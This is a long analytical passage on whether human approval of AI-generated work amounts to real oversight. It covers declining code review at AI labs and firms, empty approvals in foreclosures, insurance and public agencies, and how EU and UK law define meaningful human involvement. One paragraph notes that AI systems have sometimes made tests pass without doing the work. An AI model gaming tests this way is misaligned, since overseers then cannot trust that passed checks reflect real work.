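Lines of code don't show who directed the work, which Anthropic has also tried to measure, using an automation scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Under the definition Bodkin and colleagues quote, AI leads when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.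 Claude was at least a collaborator, a lower level on the scale, in more than 90 per cent of the work.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the work. Correcting a system's course takes some understanding, but a researcher may only need to see that a training run has crashed and tell the system to try again. Like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the scale doesn't separate close supervision from almost none, so the 26 per cent could include both.

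Figures on how often people step in are more informative, but still ambiguous. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 article from Help Net Security, reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. Anthropic staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, success is judged by a Claude model, which looks for sessions in which the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. If the user overlooks an error, there is no correction to count, and the model has to detect the error itself. A fall in interventions is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in the analyst's override rate.

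Laboratories also rely on what their staff tell them. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company considers somewhat too high. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

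According to a summary by Globaia, METR later examined Anthropic's work from the inside and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping researchers. METR also estimated that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. If the summary is accurate, the work that Claude leads probably includes little of those parts.

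### One company doubles its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of a mid-sized software company, examines the effect on review in more detail. It analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

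The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

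The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Given the growth in volume, these percentages imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on roughly 1.7 times as many.

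| What people did with each pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The reviewers did at least as much work as before. Together they commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, roughly in line with the growth in their number, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Meanwhile, approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. This can happen without anyone becoming lazy or careless. People with limited attention received far more work, and the company sent most of the excess to machines.

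He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Reviewers also scrutinized AI code no less than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. But a comparison within each month can't detect a decline that affects all code alike, and the company-wide figures point to one.

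The quality measures cover only a short period, and they miss many defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Engineers undo only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer if they read less. The results are therefore good evidence that quality did not collapse immediately, but weak evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

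Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories run by 224 organisations that work on AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traces of AI, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. The true share is probably much higher, because many tools leave no trace.

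The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. The increase was 202 per cent for contributors with traces of AI use and 132 per cent for the others, some of whom presumably used AI undetected.

People reviewed about 80 per cent of merged pull requests with no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors, so it probably comes from a few projects with many pull requests.

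Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so they can't say how much of the code AI wrote. Part of the fall comes from changes in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40 per cent in projects active throughout. Even so, these accounts matter more than they used to, because their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5 to 15 per cent.

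Comments fell most steeply. By June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines was 46 per cent of its early 2024 level on pull requests without traces of AI, and 36 per cent on those with traces. Both figures use the same baseline because the researchers detected no AI-written pull requests in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues take the fall as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Their monthly counts also let readers separate the effect of fewer comments from that of longer pull requests.

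| Pull requests that people reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, whether or not it showed signs of AI use. Most of the fall in comments per line, however, comes from pull requests getting longer. Whether that is worrying depends on what the extra lines contain. The line count includes files generated by tools, which hardly anyone needs to read. But if most of the new lines are original logic, reviewers are discussing each piece of it less than half as often as before.

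Comments are an imperfect measure of a reviewer's attention for other reasons too. Cleaner code gives a reviewer less to object to, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. A reviewer may also read every line and approve without comment, or discuss a problem with a colleague outside the comments.

AI may also contribute to comments that are counted as human. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 per cent used it to generate comments with a person involved, and between 13 and 23 per cent let it do so autonomously. If a reviewer asks one AI system to explain what another has written, then posts a comment drafted by the system she asked, this still counts as a human review. The help may have improved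 her understanding of the code, or she may have handed over the review as well. The survey does not support the idea that AI review makes the volume manageable, and interviews suggested that developers may turn to it because they have too much to review.

Findings from other research on open-source projects seem to conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Projects approved such work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members, the reverse of the pattern for unaided work. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Both findings could be true if projects let many AI contributions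 through unread and take more rounds to review the rest, although differences between the samples might also explain them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites further evidence that AI contributions put more pressure on reviewers and lead open-source projects to adopt defensive practices.

### Engineers who no longer read the code

Some people who build AI systems say they have stopped reading most of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, wrote that there is no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

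Anthropic quotes an anonymous employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Another employee had not written any code for about five months, though people who stop writing code may still read it carefully.

These remarks can't show how common the practice is. Selsam's comes from a personal statement on AI risk, and people who write such statements are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, engineers gain little professionally by admitting that they don't read the code they are responsible for, and the admissions are consistent with what He and colleagues measured elsewhere.

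Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes much the same change as progress. His July 2026 guide to adopting AI places Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues describe the third step, automated reviews check the agents' work and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something needs their attention. On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run while people state what they want and watch for exceptions.

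### Is review by exception proper supervision?

Programmers have long relied on machine output that they don't read. A compiler translates their code into instructions for a processor, and hardly anybody checks those instructions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. One could see a request in English as the next step. A company can then test whether the software does what it should, without asking an engineer to read every line. Human review was incomplete even in early 2024, when more than a fifth of the merged pull requests in Bodkin and colleagues' data had not been reviewed by a person.

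AI may also make supervision easier. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs, and that a company can monitor the systems continuously, which employees would not accept. Automated review can also find real bugs. Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that doing so earlier would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That would be a substantial gain, because the checks in use at the time had missed all of those bugs. But the estimate doesn't show that AI could replace the human reviewers, because it leaves out every bug that people caught before release, and Claude might have missed some of those.

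The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks. A programming language has precise rules, so a compiler's output is either faithful to the code or not. A request in English leaves much unsaid, and the model has to guess the rest. The function that ignored refunds in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment came from a wrong guess, yet it passed its tests. AI systems have also sometimes made tests pass without doing the work, a form of reward hacking, so a passed test is weaker evidence when the system could have tampered with it.

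Review by exception depends on something recognising the exceptions. If the model that reviews the code misses the same problem as the model that wrote it, nobody will be alerted. Suppose automated checks flag 50 of 1,000 pull requests, including 14 of the 20 that contain a serious defect. Engineers can read those 50 carefully and fix all 14, but the other six defective pull requests are among the 950 that nobody reads. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the six, an engineer would have to read about 370 of the 950, chosen at random, and recognise any defect she came to.

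Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Automation can affect both. Faster production creates more to check, but automation can also free researchers to do the checking and give them better tools for it. But researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. For Chan and colleagues, oversight includes both understanding a process and being able to control it. By that standard, managing by exception can be proper supervision, as long as the person who receives an exception still understands the system well enough to deal with it.

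A large software company could test whether human reading still prevents enough faults to justify the time it takes. It could take pull requests that had passed every automated check, have engineers read a random half, and follow both halves for several months. Suppose 1 per cent of the unread ones later caused a serious fault and reading would have reduced that to 0.7 per cent. The company would need about 15,000 pull requests in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 a month, so it would have enough in four or five months. It already leaves about a third of its pull requests without human review. Choosing some of these at random would add a little risk, because the company could no longer pick the safest ones, but it would learn how many serious faults human review prevents.

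Even a clear result would not show whether people could still take over. Engineers might find almost nothing by reading each pull request, but the reading might still maintain the knowledge they need when a whole system fails. To measure that, the company would have to compare a team that had stopped reading the code with one that had kept reading it. It would give each team a serious fault in code that AI wrote, take away its AI tools and time the repair.

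## Where has human approval turned out to be empty, and how did it come to light?

Few organisations outside software keep records that show whether anybody read a document before approving it. An empty approval usually becomes public because somebody sues, talks to a reporter or notices an absurd mistake. Some people have admitted under oath that they didn't read what they signed, while other claims are still allegations that the organisation denies. The clearest admissions come from a case that didn't involve AI.

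### Robo-signing

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take the house of someone who has stopped paying the mortgage. It can win without a trial if one of its employees swears in an affidavit to what the loan records show. Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which managed loans for lenders. In June 2010, Thomas Cox, a lawyer for a Maine homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury, questioned him under oath.

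According to the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), his team brought him about 400 documents a day. He checked the amounts owed against GMAC's computer system and looked at the borrower's name, but did not read the rest, inspect the attached documents or appear before the notary. He estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes, but 400 in an eight-hour day would leave about 72 seconds for each.

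Stephan's pay didn't depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company procedure. He relied on GMAC's outside lawyers to make sure the documents were accurate, while the lawyers needed his oath to prove the same facts to a court. Employees at other companies described similar arrangements in depositions that ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collected in *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. A Chase employee said she had personal knowledge that her staff had personal knowledge, and a OneWest Bank employee spent no more than 30 seconds on each document.

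Much of this had been available for years. A Florida court had penalised GMAC for the same practices in 2006, and Stephan had already given depositions in Florida and New Jersey. Cox, a volunteer, had set out to expose the process, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?* Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought the case against Bradbury, asked the court to keep the deposition secret, and the court refused. GMAC then halted evictions in 23 states, as the ABA Journal reported in *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*.

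The trial court found that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay $23,779.36 of Bradbury's costs. In *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld the decision not to consider contempt. One judge dissented, pointing out that a careless or invented affidavit can look trustworthy on paper. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement, described in HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012). It covered robo-signing and several other abuses, so the sum doesn't measure the cost of the unread affidavits alone.

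### Insurance claims

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect this doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise, according to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's 2023 ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx system flagged claims for tests or treatments that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed off on rejecting these claims in batches, according to former employees cited in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023).

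Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, also quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

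Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, later spoke to ProPublica under her own name about other kinds of review. A company dashboard from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and colleagues had told her they couldn't do the job well in that time. Even four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds. Spending four minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

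Cigna said it created PxDx to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings. It also denied using the algorithm to reject claims without review and said the dashboard scores did not track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. None of these replies explains how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. Two members sued Cigna in California, alleging that it had broken the state's insurance rules. Their complaint, as The Hospitalist describes it, gives the same average time as ProPublica, so it is not a second measurement.

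The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, alleges mainly that reviewers were not free to disagree, rather than that they had no time. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, developed nH Predict, which projects how long a patient will need care such as rehabilitation. The health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents, that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected number of days, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts. If that goal applied to each patient, a 20-day projection would leave about five hours' leeway.

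The families of two deceased members sued in 2023, alleging that the tool had overridden doctors' decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, replied that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the member's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

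Nearly three years into the case, the court has yet to settle that dispute. In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they could sue on behalf of other members. In August, the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence, which the families said came too late.

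### Decisions by public bodies

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action officials should consider next. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials showing that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Rejecting a recommendation therefore takes more work, which gives an unsure official a reason to accept it.

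In response to an information request, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations and that there are no targets for how many of them officials accept. This account appears in a decision by the ICO, the UK's information regulator. Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the group's 94-page submission objects to "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

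Lawyers for migrants told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The rule allows this, so a blank record doesn't show whether the official thought hard about the case or didn't look at it. The training materials are good evidence that the system makes it easier to agree than to disagree, but they can't show how often officials agree with a bad recommendation.

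When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer fills out a questionnaire with her answers, and a system called VioGén scores her risk of further violence. The score affects how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule it, but they accept it about 95 per cent of the time, officials told the *New York Times* (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, reprinted in The Star, 2024).

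Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had published the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. It also reported that officers raised the score in only 5 per cent of cases and did so less when they felt overworked, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The interior ministry had refused to let Eticas examine its data. Ministry sources then dismissed the audit because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had made more than five million assessments, as the newspaper elDiario.es reported in an article the same database reproduces. That is a fair objection to what Eticas concluded about women's experiences. It does little damage to the 95 per cent, which officials later gave themselves. (A high acceptance rate can also mean that the scores are usually right.)

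In Poland, the interview format limited what clerks at job centres could contribute. Between 2014 and 2019, they questioned unemployed people with the help of a computer. The questions seemed open-ended, but the clerks had to fit the answers into fixed lists, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. As HIIG describes, an algorithm then assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Applicants did not know how this worked, so they could easily have believed that the clerk was assessing them.

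The government's own evaluation found that 44 per cent of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it, without anyone having to establish how much the clerks had really decided.

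### Invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000 and appeared on the department's website in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited papers that didn't exist and alerted the media. Emails released by the department show that it passed a journalist's questions to Deloitte and wanted an answer the same day.

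The department quietly posted a corrected version of Deloitte's report on a Friday before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, describe more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes, and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted using AI and later apologised in a letter to the head of the department (Deloitte, 2025). It refunded just over A$97,000 (CFO Dive), about 22 per cent of the price. The department corrected the report again in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

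Lawyers have made the same mistake far more often. A lawyer who signs a court filing is supposed to have checked that the cases it cites exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list of court decisions about filings in which a party relied on material invented by AI. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor that checked the list, reported 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

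The list has grown much faster in 2026 than in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Charlotin had listed 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. That is fewer than two a day, compared with about five a day since then. The rate was much the same before and after May, so the problem may have stopped accelerating, though the count also depends on how quickly Charlotin hears about new decisions. The count includes people who represented themselves in court, so it overstates the number of professionals who failed to check.

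An invented citation proves that nobody looked up that source, or that somebody did and ignored the result. Somebody may still have read the document, since a partner at a consulting firm could read every page and correct half the argument without opening a footnote. Stephan's testimony is much stronger evidence of empty approval, because he described what he did with every affidavit he signed.

### Comparing the routes of discovery

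It is easier to show that a reviewer was inattentive with evidence of her routine than with evidence of a single mistake. The ways these cases became public differ in which kind of evidence they provide and in what they need to work.

| Route | Example | Does the work have to be wrong? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning under oath | GMAC | No, but somebody has to contest it | A lawyer who asks how the signer works |
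| Internal time records and former staff | Cigna | No | Somebody willing to pass them on |
| Court-ordered disclosure | UnitedHealth | Somebody has to claim harm | Years of litigation |
| Information requests | IPIC | No | A public body and a persistent requester |
| Visible errors | Deloitte, court filings | Yes | A reader who checks the sources |

Time records are the most useful of these because they also cover work that nobody complained about. However, they can't prove that a file was read. An average of 1.2 seconds rules out reading, but eight minutes wouldn't show that the doctor spent that time on the file.

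Drafts can also help show whether someone checked the work, if anyone keeps them. Suppose a police officer signs a report that an AI system wrote from his body camera audio. If the police department saves the AI's draft, a defence lawyer can see whether he changed anything before signing. Otherwise, she has to ask him in court, months later, how carefully he read one report among hundreds.

A lawsuit needs someone with enough at stake to file it. American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of those denials, according to federal data cited by OPB. The PxDx list focused on tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay such a bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. If they are right, patients had little reason to contest the claims that doctors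 examined least.

### Unread and correct

Most known cases came to light through a mistake or a complaint. If someone approves a document without reading it and it happens to be right, there is usually nothing to complain about, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common empty approval is.

During the foreclosure scandal, American regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 mortgage servicers and found that the people who signed affidavits had often not checked them (*Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, 2011). Yet the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their loans, and only a limited number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was already paying under a trial agreement. The regulators could not estimate an overall error rate, because they had not gone through each loan's full payment history and had picked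 some files in response to complaints. But it seems likely that many of the unread affidavits concerned real debts.

Banks defended themselves with this kind of argument, insisting that they had not wrongly evicted anyone. Even if true, this would not have answered the complaint about the affidavits. A court accepts an oath in place of live testimony because the signer is supposed to know the facts, and Stephan didn't know them even in the cases the banks got right.

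A firm can have fewer scandals than another even though its reviewers check less. Say that reviewers at one firm leave 10 per cent of drafts unread, and its AI system makes a mistake in 5 per cent of drafts. At a second firm, reviewers read nothing, but the system makes a mistake in only 0.1 per cent. Out of 100,000 drafts, the first firm sends out 500 wrong ones that nobody read, and the second sends out 100. If outsiders are equally likely to notice each one, they will catch the first firm five times as often. Reviewers also have less reason to check a better system, so empty approval could become more common while exposures become rarer.

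The same caution applies to the most disturbing figure about VioGén. A judicial review examined the cases of 98 women killed by a current or former partner, 55 of whom the system had rated at negligible or low risk. That figure means little without knowing what share of all assessed women get those ratings. If four-fifths did, the women rated higher would have been killed at about three times the rate of the others, and the scores would have been informative. Higher ratings also bring more protection, which may prevent some deaths and make the scores look less accurate than they are. The 55 deaths show that low scores can be terribly wrong. To learn whether officers could have known better, someone would have to examine the information they had in a sample of all low-risk cases, including the many in which nothing further happened.

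Whether empty approval is exposed also depends on whom the mistakes hurt. A patient may complain about a claim that an insurer wrongly rejected, but nobody complains about one it wrongly paid. Similarly, the insurance analyst's clients have reason to object only when a premium is too high. If 1 per cent of her sixty daily drafts contain a wrong premium and half of those are too high, a client has grounds to object about once every three days, but would first have to know the correct premium. Even then, the company would probably correct it without asking whether she had read the other two hundred drafts she approved in the meantime.

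## Who answers for the work in law and in the professions?

In much of Europe, someone who is refused a loan has more rights if a machine made the decision than if a person did. A company can therefore gain by saying that an employee decided, so the law needs a test of whether that is true.

These rules mostly don't apply to the insurance analyst's own letters, because she assesses commercial buildings and data protection law protects people, not the companies that own the buildings. Suppose she takes a job at a bank that lends to consumers. An AI system recommends refusing someone a loan, and she approves the refusal after ten seconds without opening the file. Laws differ on whether that counts as her decision.

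### Automated decisions in EU law

In 1978, France barred its courts from basing an assessment of anyone's behaviour solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea from that ban to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest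 the result.

Europe's data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let the bank avoid all this with one click, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The draft required more than "a token gesture", according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision had to assess all the relevant data. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* reports that a company could not escape the article by having employees rubber-stamp software-generated profiles.

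The analyst has the authority and perhaps the competence, but she hasn't assessed the data. By the regulators' standard, the bank automated the refusal. But the Working Party was only an advisory body, so a court could disagree.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court ruled on a related problem, in which one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

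This left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. To close this gap, the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The ruling also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

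The ruling depends on how far the score determined the outcome, and the judges didn't examine what the lender's staff did. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, staff click through the refusals, while at the other they read every file and nearly always agree with the score. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is less obvious that the second does. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to the analyst's bank, which runs its own system, because the judges were worried about a loophole that arises with three parties.

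A later ruling, in February 2025, strengthened the applicant's right to an explanation. According to Rijo, a company must now explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and if it claims a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the regulator or a court.

The largest recent penalty under Article 22 concerns decisions that, according to the regulator, no person made. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated drivers with low ratings, some of them permanently. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, it denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that people are now involved in such decisions. Biçer (2026), in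 *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports the same reply and Uber's view that the fine is disproportionate. This case does not test whether token human involvement is enough, but how much those people do would matter in any future case.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found in March that a draft compromise between EU governments appeared to drop the change.

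### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

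The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take account of the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. She also has to review the decision before the company applies it. The ICO expects this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and it wants companies to record what the reviewer did.

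Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The regulator agrees here with Brennan-Marquez and colleagues rather than with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a tester's understanding can count.

The ICO also studied how employers use automated recruitment tools, and came close to answering the ten-second question. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. One case study describes a manager who has been trained to review every candidate. But he reads the answers of candidates marked green, looks at some marked amber, and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

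A manager can therefore make a human decision about one candidate and an automated decision about the next, using the same screen. This is sensible, since the rejected candidate is the one who needs protection. It also means that a company can't defend its whole hiring process by showing that it took care over the people it hired.

The analyst's refusal would count as automated under this guidance too, but the bank would not necessarily have broken the law. It could provide the safeguards and admit that the system decides. The British approach therefore gives companies less reason than a ban does to pretend that a person decides, though they still have some, because explaining decisions and answering challenges costs money.

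The same Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as automated if an officer could intervene but never does, which brings the test close to a legal definition of nominal control.

Ministers can use regulations to change what counts as meaningful human involvement, with Parliament's approval. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions but had not published it by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

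### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and the organisation that uses it more than the individual decision. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess consumers' creditworthiness, screen job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

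Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Outside that special case, neither article clearly requires anyone to examine each recommendation. A bank could train the analyst, give her an override button and warn her about automation bias, and she could still approve a refusal in ten seconds. If she had too many files to do anything else, a regulator could argue that the bank had not given her the necessary support. The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because people can know about a bias and still be unable to resist it.

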